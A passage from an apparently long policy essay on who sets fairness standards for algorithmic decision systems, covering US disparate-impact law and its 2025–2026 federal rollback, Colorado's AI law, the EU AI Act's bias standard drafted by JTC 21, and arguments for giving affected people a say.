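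*Ricci v. DeStefano* shows that the pressure to balance outcomes exists. New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide which firefighters to promote. White candidates did better than the others, and the city threw out the results, saying it feared a disparate-impact suit. The lender Upstart resisted that pressure and risked a lawsuit by rejecting its monitor's limit on lost accuracy. One lender's refusal doesn't show what most firms do, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that balancing is the only safe course.

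### Whether choosing a fairer model is disparate treatment

The firefighters who lost their chance of promotion sued New Haven, and in *Ricci* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them. The city had discarded the test results because of the candidates' race. It could have justified this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case, and it had no such basis. The Court decided the case under Title VII and left the constitutional question open. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cites Justice Scalia's warning in *Ricci* that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later.

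New Haven took away results people had already earned. Choosing between models before anyone applies is different, and the Court said in *Ricci* that an employer designing a test may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. In the Upstart search, no version of the model used race as an input, and the monitor used estimates of race only to compare versions. Under any version, two applicants with the same data would have received the same decision regardless of race.

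The Office of Legal Counsel holds that an action that is neutral on its face is still intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because members of some group are then "balanced down". The dispute is mainly about whether discrimination means only applying different rules to different people, or also covers choosing one rule for everybody because of its racial results. A search for a fairer model classifies nobody, so the narrower definition does not cover it, but the broader one makes it suspect from the start.

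The Office's support for the broader meaning is weak. It cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting districts, and Justice Alito's dissent when the Court declined to hear a challenge to a school's admissions policy. A dissent doesn't make law, and choosing between two lending models doesn't sort people by race the way drawing a voting district by race does.

Both sides can cite *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). An advocacy group claimed that Texas had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court accepted that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and said that housing authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools. But it warned that liability for a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional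 questions and might drive defendants to adopt quotas. A race-neutral search looks lawful under existing precedent, but that may change, since the Court has become more hostile to the use of race.

The objection applies more strongly to some debiasing methods than to others. Separate pass marks for different races are plainly disparate treatment, and the 1991 Act that wrote disparate impact into Title VII also banned them for employment tests. Amsterdam's reweighting is harder to classify, because it weighted past cases by nationality but produced a model that never used nationality. Changing the health-risk tool's label from cost to illness is the easiest to defend, because the programme was for sick patients and predicting illness made sense whatever its effect on the racial balance.

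### Removing barriers or balancing groups

Defenders of the doctrine also deny that its purpose is balance. The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, replied to the Justice Department that the doctrine ensures employers use job-related criteria. On this view, a disparity is a reason to examine a practice, but the practice is unlawful only if the employer can't justify it.

*Griggs* supports this reading. Duke Power's diploma rule would have excluded about two-thirds of white men in North Carolina as well. Dropping it opened jobs to people of both races, and white applicants lost only an advantage that had no proven connection with the work. Similarly, the model that the monitor preferred in the Upstart search would have increased the total number of accepted loans.

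The defence still leaves race in the doctrine, because an equally pointless requirement that excluded every group in the same proportion would be lawful. Race therefore helps determine which pointless requirements an employer must drop, and a strict believer in colour-blindness can object to that.

The Office of Legal Counsel has more trouble with this defence than it admits. In its view, an employer's refusal to adopt an alternative that works just as well and causes less disparity can be evidence of intentional discrimination. But if the two practices work equally well, the smaller disparity may be the employer's only reason to switch, and the Office also considers a switch made for that purpose to be discrimination. The Office can escape the contradiction by saying, as defenders of disparate impact do, that the employer is removing an unjustified barrier and not balancing groups.

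A last reply is that Congress enacted the doctrine. This matters a great deal for who may change it, but it can't answer the constitutional objection, because Congress can't require anything the Constitution forbids.

### The narrower reading of Title VII

The Office does not ask courts to strike the disparate-impact provisions down. It proposes to read them as a way of exposing hidden intent, so that a disparity counts only when it makes intentional discrimination likely. Three limits follow from this:

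- The employer need only show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose.
- The claimant must prove that this practice, and not some outside cause, produced the disparity.
- The claimant must identify an alternative that is equally effective, counting its cost, and that causes less disparity.

These limits would change the outcome of familiar cases. The Office lists high-school graduation requirements among the practices that are "presumptively job-related", but Duke Power lost its case partly over such a requirement. The Office replies that the company probably did intend to discriminate, citing its segregated facilities and the timing of its tests. That may well be true, but the Supreme Court accepted the finding that the company had no such intent and ruled against it anyway.

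The third limit also depends on the words "equally effective", which Congress did not write and the Office inserts in square brackets when it quotes the statute. The Office takes the phrase from *Wards Cove* and from an earlier opinion that only four justices joined, but the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*.

This limit could determine the outcome of nearly every case about algorithms. The Office says that the employer wins if the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is "reasonably debatable", so a claimant would need a fairer model with no plausible drawback. Upstart's dispute was about credit, not employment, but it shows how easily a company could meet such a test, because two teams of experts could not agree on whether a modest loss of accuracy mattered.

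The opinion does not extend to age discrimination because age, unlike race, is not a suspect basis for official decisions under the Constitution. The constitutional objection therefore does not apply to the nationwide age claim in *Mobley v. Workday*.

### From argument to federal policy

Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, review their pending cases and reconsider existing court settlements. Most of the changes in the table below carry out that order.

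| Date | Action | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Executive Order 14281 | Federal enforcement priorities | The statutes and private lawsuits |
| December 2025 | Justice Department rule on Title VI | Ends disparate-impact liability for recipients of the department's funds | The ban on intentional discrimination |
| April 2026 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule on lending, effective 21 July | Removes disparate impact from the main credit regulation | The credit statute, which courts interpret, and the Fair Housing Act |
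| June 2026 | Justice Department opinion on Title VII | The legal advice that governs the EEOC | Title VII and the courts' precedents |
| August 2026 | FTC policy statement | The FTC stops bringing disparate-impact claims | State laws and other parties' claims |
| October 2026 | EEOC move to rescind its 1978 guidelines | Would withdraw the interpretive parts, including the four-fifths rule | Title VII |

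Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers programmes that receive federal money, including many police forces and courts. Its text forbids only intentional discrimination, as the Department of Justice (2025) points out. The ban on disparate impact came from regulations that the department first adopted in 1966. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that private citizens could not sue to enforce those regulations, so when the department rescinded them, nobody else could bring the same claims against recipients of its funding. If a police force uses federal money to run a biased prediction tool, a claimant relying on Title VI now has to prove that the discrimination was intentional.

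Title VII is different because the doctrine is in the statute and workers can sue. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the June opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) likewise reports that the opinion changes neither the law nor private claimants' right to sue. A court could adopt the Office's reasoning, but until one does, an employer that relies on it takes a risk.

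The law on credit is less certain. Unlike Title VII, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not spell out a disparate-impact test. The regulation implementing the Act did, and the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) traces that "effects test" back to 1977. The CFPB has now withdrawn the test and says the statute never allowed disparate-impact claims. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree. For a company like Upstart, the remaining legal threat comes from private claimants, state officials and any later administration.

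In its statement, the FTC also objects to how disparities are measured. Lenders often have no record of borrowers' race, so investigators estimate it from surnames and addresses. The FTC cites critics who find high error rates for minorities. This is a fair criticism, and Upstart's monitor had the same difficulty. But unreliable estimates are a reason to demand wide margins of error or better data, not to conclude that the disparities are absent.

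### States that kept disparate impact

Several states have moved the other way. In December 2025 New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules that set out disparate-impact liability under the state's anti-discrimination law and apply it to automated tools. New York's legislature wrote disparate-impact liability into the employment provisions of the state's Human Rights Law. Firms hiring in these states therefore still have to justify the disparities a model produces, whatever the EEOC decides.

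New Jersey's rules come from an agency, so a later administration could withdraw them, much as the CFPB withdrew its own, but undoing New York's amendment would take another act of the legislature. Executive Order 14281 also directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws or whether those laws violate the Constitution.

### Colorado and xAI

Colorado tried to create a duty specifically for AI. Its May 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The law listed the protected groups but didn't specify a fairness metric or an acceptable gap between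 groups, so companies would have set most of the corrective standard themselves.

Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. He wrote to legislators that anti-discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent, and he urged them to reconsider. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

Before that date, xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law. It claimed that Colorado was violating its freedom of speech by forcing it to change what its models produce. That claim is more persuasive for a chatbot's essay on immigration than for a score that ranks job applicants, and the law was mainly about decisions like hiring. If a court treated every score as protected speech, automated decisions would be very hard to regulate.

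The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. The Colorado law's definition of algorithmic discrimination was especially vulnerable to the equal-protection argument because it exempted systems used solely to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. New Haven could at least say that it was trying to obey a neutral rule, whereas Colorado's law explicitly accepted different treatment for some purposes and not for others.

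No court settled the matter. The lawsuit was stayed, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced the law with one built around notifying the people affected. The original law's duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination never took effect. The governor had wanted changes from the beginning, so the lawsuit alone does not explain the change.

A duty to give notice does not require any particular distribution of outcomes, so it should be much less open to the charge that it compels balancing. The FTC still objected in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in July, which named the revised Colorado law as a reason a company might be tempted to steer its system's outputs. The FTC argued that such steering may deceive consumers even if the company is trying to obey state law, although truthful disclosure might avoid the problem.

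A demand for disclosure is reasonable, but "accuracy" means little until someone specifies what the system should predict. The health-risk tool predicted cost accurately and illness badly. A developer who changed its label from cost to illness would make it worse at predicting cost and better at predicting illness, without suppressing the truth.

The FTC's two statements are also in some tension. In July it proposed using the law on unfair and deceptive practices against some corrections of discrimination, and in August it said the same law gives it no power over discrimination. The FTC can make the serious legal argument that the statute covers deception but not discrimination. In practice, though, the agency would pursue a company that secretly adjusted a model to treat groups more equally, but would bring no disparate-impact claim against one whose model treated them unequally. Free Press'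 *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* accuses the agency of "picking sides" about how to address bias. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026) asks it, on behalf of nine organisations, to withdraw the proposal.

### A federal definition of the neutral chatbot

The federal government has also set a corrective standard. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which the large language models that federal agencies buy must meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers should not deliberately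 build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The Office of Management and Budget then issued guidance on contracts in December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into their contract terms and ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and summaries of how a model works. Users must also have a way to report outputs that break the rules. Vendors do not have to hand over their model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A buyer can learn much about a developer's intentions from these documents, but can't measure whether the model is neutral without a shared test. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests could give different results for the same model, and the principles include no rule for choosing between them.

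The order identifies bias mainly with diversity, equity and inclusion, which it names as its example of an ideological dogma. It includes under that heading suppressing facts about race or sex, manipulating racial or sexual representation, and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Almost everyone would agree that Google's images of Black Vikings fail on historical accuracy. But the order bans manipulating representation and doesn't specify what an unmanipulated picture of a football team looks like, a question Google also left open.

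Unconscious bias and systemic racism are also subjects of empirical research, some of it strong and some disputed. A model that applied the truth-seeking principle would report the evidence for each. A vendor worried about a contract might instead have the model avoid the concepts, which would build in a political judgment in the name of neutrality. The order would have been closer to its own ideal if it had named no dogmas, or had named dogmas from more than one side.

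Its reach is limited because a government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to tell companies what to sell. But a developer that maintains one model for all its customers has a reason to make that model meet the government's terms.

### What an election authorises

An elected government can claim a mandate that neither OpenAI nor Upstart has. The argument for colour-blindness is also a public reason, since people of any party can understand and assess the idea that the state should treat citizens as individuals. Voters would have little power over a standard if they could not change it by replacing the people who set it, so reversal is not a defect in itself. Congress rejected part of *Wards Cove* in 1991, and few would say that this made the law less legitimate.

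Every federal change in the table came from the executive branch, and Congress has not repealed the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII. An elected president is entitled to choose enforcement priorities and argue for a new reading of a statute, but not to amend it. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) notes that neither an agency nor the president can repeal a law that Congress passed.

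Agencies have procedures, such as public comment, that could give a change more authority, but they have had little effect here. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its lending rule, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Comments are not votes, and organised campaigns can produce thousands of them, but the public has very little influence in a process where so much opposition changes nothing.

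The FTC shows how much a standard can depend on who holds a few seats. In March 2022 its four members split evenly over whether unfair business practices include discrimination. By October a fifth member had joined, and a majority took the position that they do. President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in June 2026. The two remaining members, both Republicans, then voted unanimously to abandon the theory, and the FTC modified earlier settlements to match. Both majorities held office lawfully, but a company that trained a model to satisfy the FTC in 2022 would have seen the agency condemn the reason for that training four years later.

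Federal standards are unstable, so firms face both agencies that regard correction as suspect and claimants who can still sue over the disparity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Some may stop testing because they think it is safer not to know about a disparity. This would be the hardest effect of the federal reversal for a later government to undo, because that government could restore the old rules quickly but could not recover measurements that nobody had taken.

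## Standards written by technical committees under the EU AI Act

In the United States, the pressure on companies to correct disparities depends on who controls the federal agencies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes tackling bias a statutory duty, which only the EU legislature can amend. But the Act doesn't specify most of the corrective standard, and private standards bodies are writing the details.

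Article 10 of the Act applies to providers, roughly the companies and public bodies that develop high-risk systems and put them on the market or into use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring consumers' credit and assessing claims for public benefits. A provider must examine its data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already forbids. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or how large a gap between groups may remain.

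These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### From the Act to the committee

Since 1985, EU legislators have set "essential requirements" for products and standards bodies have worked out the technical detail, as the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk systems. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts these standards. The Commission assesses each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's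 Official Journal.

Once a harmonised standard is cited, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat the provider as complying with the parts of the Act that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Providers may use another method, but they must then show that it satisfies Article 10. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outside inspector has to agree with its reading of the standard before the system goes on sale.

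*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU had never before used technical standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights. A committee can measure how hot a toaster's casing gets, and people with different politics mostly agree on what counts as a burn, but they disagree on how much more often a hiring tool may reject one group than another.

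### The draft on bias

JTC 21's draft standard on bias is prEN 18283. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), experts reviewed it at a three-day workshop in Delft in January and aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June. Next comes a public enquiry, in which countries vote and outsiders can comment. The German standards body DIN lists a draft dated November 2026 on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The companion draft in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is dated October 2026, but its German enquiry opened on 11 September, so the enquiry on bias will probably open in October.

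Working drafts are confidential, so outsiders can see little more than the published scope. The draft sets requirements for assessing and treating bias that comes from data or from design choices in the algorithm. This includes bias that is, in DIN's words, "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

Some limit like this is necessary, since every classifier has to treat people differently. But the wording refers to what the provider and deployer want, not what the people being scored want. On a narrow reading of the scope, the American health-risk tool had no unwanted bias, because it predicted cost, as its manufacturer had specified. A broader reading is also possible, because the manufacturer presumably didn't want to pass over sicker Black patients, and the scope refers to the AI Act, which covers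 unlawful discrimination. The standard would need to make providers question the specification itself to catch this kind of fault.

Other drafts cover related parts of the corrective standard. One defines how to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. The risk-management draft covers risks to fundamental rights and sets out how to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. CEN and CENELEC have already published *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), but *Standardised bias?* stresses that it is a technical specification and not a full standard.

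Under the checklist the Commission will use to judge the finished standards, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should avoid interpreting legal requirements. These two criteria are hard to satisfy together in a standard on bias. Letting providers choose how large a gap between groups to tolerate leaves room for arbitrary choice, but fixing the limit at, say, 10% takes a position on what counts as discrimination, which is a legal question.

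The committee could avoid choosing the groups, metric and threshold itself by standardising only the procedure, so that each provider has to choose them and record its reasons. The provider would still be setting the standard, but this would improve on the product teams that keep no record of their fairness requirements.

### The charge that debiasing leaves discrimination to the seller

In *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), Balayn and Gürses warned of this outcome while the Act was still a proposal. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, commissioned the report but did not adopt it as its own position.

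Balayn and Gürses argue that once lawmakers describe discrimination as a fault in a dataset or model, repairing it falls to whoever can change either one. Providers then decide what counts as discrimination, when it has occurred and how much correction is enough, which they think lawmakers should decide. Treating discrimination as a technical fault also takes the system's purpose for granted, which Amsterdam's Participation Council refused to do.

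The report supports debiasing only for the narrow applications it suits. It also calls for affected people to be able to trigger independent audits and contest harmful systems.

The critique convincingly describes what happens when nobody else sets the standard. It is a weaker objection to the Act that eventually passed, which bans some uses of AI outright and requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. A harmonised standard could also take discretion away from providers by naming a metric and a limit. The committee that wrote it would then have the power that Balayn and Gürses fear providers will have, so its membership would matter a great deal.

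### Sensitive data

To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, a provider usually has to know or estimate who belongs to that group. EU data protection law generally forbids the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and other "special categories" unless an exception applies. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, created an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The provider may use such data only where strictly necessary, after establishing that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict access to the data, may not pass them to anyone else, must record why it needed them, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In its 2025 Omnibus proposal, the Commission sought to extend the exception beyond high-risk systems.

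Even when an exception lets a company use data on ethnicity, a company that has never asked applicants for it still has to ask or estimate, as Upstart's monitor did. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories of data, so providers can test for bias on them more easily and may concentrate on them.

Balayn and Gürses want strict limits on access to sensitive data for debiasing, and they oppose increasing the surveillance of minorities for this purpose. A file that records people's ethnicity can be stolen or put to another use, which is a serious danger. But a provider without such data can't find many of the disparities it is supposed to correct. Members of a minority could reasonably prefer either the risk of misused data or the risk of undetected bias, and under Article 10 the provider is the first to judge whether it needs their data.

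### Who drafts and who votes

National standards bodies appoint the experts who draft the text. These bodies also vote on it, and approval requires support from enough countries, representing enough of the population. Commission officials attend as observers and cannot vote.

In January 2026 the countries voted down the draft on quality management, which failed on both counts and drew 1,288 comments, ETUC reports. If a draft passes, comments may have much less effect. Under an exceptional measure that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted to speed up the AI standards, they can skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. If the bias draft takes this route, the first version to give providers a presumption of conformity could contain faults that commenters had already pointed out.

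Estimates of JTC 21's membership conflict. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members, of whom 55% came from companies (54) or consultancies (24). The European Commission (2025) replied that more than 200 experts were registered. It later cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That survey drew 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and ETUC cautions in its newsletter that the responses may not be representative.

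Both claims could be true, depending on how the 24 consultants among the campaigners' 143 names are classified. Companies account for 38% of the names. Counting the consultants as business raises that share to 55%, but if they count as independents, 62% of the members come from outside companies. A consultant's independence depends on who the clients are, and outsiders can't check this because the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert.

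### Expertise and the cost of attending

The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical skill, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This is a good reason to involve engineers. A common standard could also prevent some harm. Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, in *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI*, warn that uncoordinated use of fairness techniques can leave some protected groups worse off.

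Expertise alone doesn't produce agreement. Alvarez and colleagues describe an experiment in which 29 research teams studied the same data on football players' skin colour and red cards. Their results varied widely, even though the question was factual. A committee on bias also has to decide which disparities are acceptable, and statistical skill helps even less with that decision.

The committee's defenders can point to the civil society groups that take part in its work. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups, an ETUC representative chairs a task group on inclusiveness, and Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies, participates actively. The Commission says civil society has clearly more experts in this work than in the work on other safety rules.

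Groups with a seat in the standards process can't always use it. At an event held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), ETUC complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. Unions have a right to give a formal opinion, which ETUC described as having "limited teeth". To influence the vote, they would have to work through 34 national members, and they don't have an expert for each one.

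EU grants average €366,000 a year for ETUC and €1.37 million for ANEC, but that money has to cover all their standards work, including AI. The Commission says EU funding offsets most of these groups' costs, but acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part still hold them back. Access is also uneven in the countries that vote. In the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), 8 of 14 member states reported having no office or contact person for small firms, civil society or academics wanting to join national standards work.

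The four stakeholder organisations that receive this official recognition and funding represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers. None of them specifically represents ethnic minorities, disabled people or benefit claimants, who are among the people biased systems are most likely to harm.

More money and seats would help, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, doubts that wider participation would supply the political and legal guidance needed to interpret the Act's requirements. That seems right, because a campaigner who persuades engineers to accept a gap of 5% instead of 10% may well have improved the standard, but the public authorised neither of them to choose the number.

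### How courts judge indirect discrimination

EU equality law already has a way to judge unequal outcomes. A neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The test resembles American disparate-impact doctrine, but European judges have no four-fifths rule to start from.

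In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought this did not appear to be a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap might count as evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. A fixed threshold applied to one year's figures would miss such a gap.

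Context mattered even more in *CHEZ* (2015), where a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, citing tampering, while those elsewhere were at about head height. The Court held that even if the company had no ethnic motive, the practice would be lawful only if no less restrictive method would work and the harm to residents was not disproportionate. That harm included the stigma of living in a district whose residents the company treated as thieves, which no fairness metric would measure. The Court left the final judgment to the Bulgarian court.

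Providers legitimately need guidance before they sell a system, because they can't wait for a court to rule on each one. But the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act, so a hiring tool that meets the harmonised standard can still break equality law. A court can also consider circumstances that the committee did not anticipate.

### The limits of the committee's mandate

The committee's authority comes indirectly from the European Parliament and the national governments that passed the Act. The Commission also has some control over the committee's work. It has already found an international standard on AI management unsuitable, partly because that standard used "risk" in a different sense from the Act. If the committee's work proves deficient, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

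This control does not cover the most contested choices. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and fits the legislation. If two metrics would both fit Article 10, the committee's preference stands. That preference determines which people bear the errors, and a mandate to work out technical detail is a weak basis for deciding that.

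The committee does worse at giving public reasons for its decisions, because it doesn't publish its agendas and minutes. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect before they are cited in the Official Journal, and that disclosing the papers behind them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that important issues remained because harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. People will therefore be able to read the rule on bias but not the arguments that led the committee to choose it.

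The Commission also rejects applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, because they would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a fair reason not to exclude them, but the committee could still publish its members' employers and clients.

Once the Commission has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. A job applicant rejected by a system that complies with the standard has no right to object formally, but she can try to persuade a government to do so, or sue under equality law if she can find out how the system treated other applicants.

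## Whether affected people have a special claim to decide

Job applicants, defendants scored by COMPAS, and patients ranked by cost in hospitals are all subject to standards that other people chose. Three arguments support giving people a say in the standards for systems that make decisions about them. The arguments start from different premises and justify different amounts of power.

### Having a stake

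Political theorists call the main premise of one argument the all-affected principle:

1. People whose interests a decision significantly affects should have a say in it, directly or through representatives.
2. A corrective standard significantly affects the people whom the system scores, because it determines who bears the system's mistakes.
3. Those people should therefore have a say in the standard.

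Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* supports the second premise by identifying whom each fairness metric serves. Judges and parole officers want to know how many future reoffenders a tool correctly identifies. Defendants, especially those from minorities, want to be no more likely than anyone else to be wrongly flagged. Any metric favours some of these people over others, so Wong regards the choice as more a political question than a technical one.

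Giving affected people a special claim is difficult because a standard affects many people besides those the system scores. A metric that leads courts to detain fewer defendants may expose the public to more violent crime, as Wong acknowledges, so the public can claim a say too. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that nobody can invite exactly the people a decision will affect, because that depends on what the participants decide, which depends on who participates. He concluded that the principle of including affected people must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which, taken literally, gives nearly everyone a say in nearly everything.

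A narrower rule would give a say only to people whom the decision-maker can force to comply. It fits Amsterdam's welfare applicants, because the city can demand their bank records. It works badly for private companies, because an employer gives orders to its staff but not to the job applicants it rejects. Under this rule, the staff would have a stronger claim than those applicants to shape the hiring model.

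It seems better to give people influence in proportion to what they stand to lose. Amsterdam hoped its model would save €2.4 million a year, which is less than €3 for each of the city's roughly 900,000 residents. A wrongly flagged applicant could face delayed payments and visits from investigators. Because her stake is far greater, she has a special claim to more influence than other residents, though not to sole control.

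### Knowing the harms

Another argument concerns what affected people know:

1. A standard can protect people only from harms that its authors know about.
2. People who live with a system know about harms that its designers miss.
3. Designers cannot reliably learn about those harms without these people's help.
4. Affected people should therefore help set the standard.

Experience reveals some harms much better than others. Someone who has had investigators search her home can explain what a wrongful flag does to a family. But the Black patients whom the health-risk tool passed over could not have reported a pattern that appeared only in the records.

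Affected people's knowledge also doesn't establish that they should decide. A court has reason to hear a witness because of what she knows, but that doesn't entitle her to decide the verdict. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) point out in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that anyone who defends participation by its results has to abandon it if another arrangement gets better results. If a survey captured everything affected people knew, the argument from their knowledge would give designers no reason to involve them further.

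Asking for people's knowledge can also wrong them. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who describes institutions that exclude a group and later expect its members to fill the resulting gaps in the institutions' knowledge. She compares this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects to make buildings accessible. Paying people for their knowledge would make the exchange fairer. Wielinga and Buijsman also suggest focusing on participation in governance, which transfers control to affected people, because participation in design demands more work from them and may mainly benefit the system's owner.

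### A way to dissent

Skirpan and Gorelick (2017), in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, object that any engineer with a dataset can build a notion of fairness into a system without allowing for disagreement. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What counts as fair depends on the community and the context, and people disagree about it.
2. An engineer who builds one definition into a system therefore claims authority over people who may reject it.
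3. That authority is legitimate only if the engineer justifies the definition in its context and gives affected people a way to assent or dissent.
4. A standard without such a channel therefore lacks authority.

The argument applies to the decision to build a system as well as to its metric. Skirpan and Gorelick think that researchers in 2017 mostly asked whether a technical method or its results were fair, and seldom whether it was fair to build the system at all. They cite Facebook, which they say classified teenagers by vulnerabilities such as feeling "worthless". Equalising error rates for boys and girls would not have addressed users' objections. They also distinguish uncontroversial objectives, such as finding tumours in scans, from disputed ones, such as predicting who will reoffend. The need for a channel is much greater when people dispute the objective.

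Skirpan and Gorelick go further, claiming that a system without such a channel cannot be fair. This confuses whether a standard is legitimate with whether it is correct, because a company could adopt an excellent standard in secret. Their first premise is also stronger than the argument needs. If a community's views determined what was fair, a member it treated badly could not say the community was mistaken. Reasonable disagreement is enough to put the engineer's authority in doubt, whether or not one side is right.

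The argument also leaves open what effect dissent must have. Amsterdam's Participation Council had a channel for dissent and used it to reject the city's model, but the city went ahead. In *Fairness*, Curto and Comim (2023) propose giving dissent more force by having developers and stakeholders agree on a system's fairness objectives before design begins, and by letting stakeholders conclude that nobody should build it. But under their proposal the developer's team identifies the stakeholders, so a company that wants a particular answer could choose people likely to give it.

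### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections:

- The demand rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a real need for legitimation.
- It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing structures of governance.
- Participation takes resources, which leads to injustice.
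- The demand is morally short-sighted, and creates oversights and moral problems of its own.
- Participation is the wrong response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it.

On the need for legitimation, Wielinga and Buijsman report his view that AI never has a pervasive impact by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already has the relevant power. They answer that social networks and search engines have their influence only because of their algorithms. This is a good reply for those companies but less convincing for a welfare office, which could investigate people long before it had a model. Still, officials can use an old power in ways that voters never considered. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities where civil servants introduced such systems at their own discretion.

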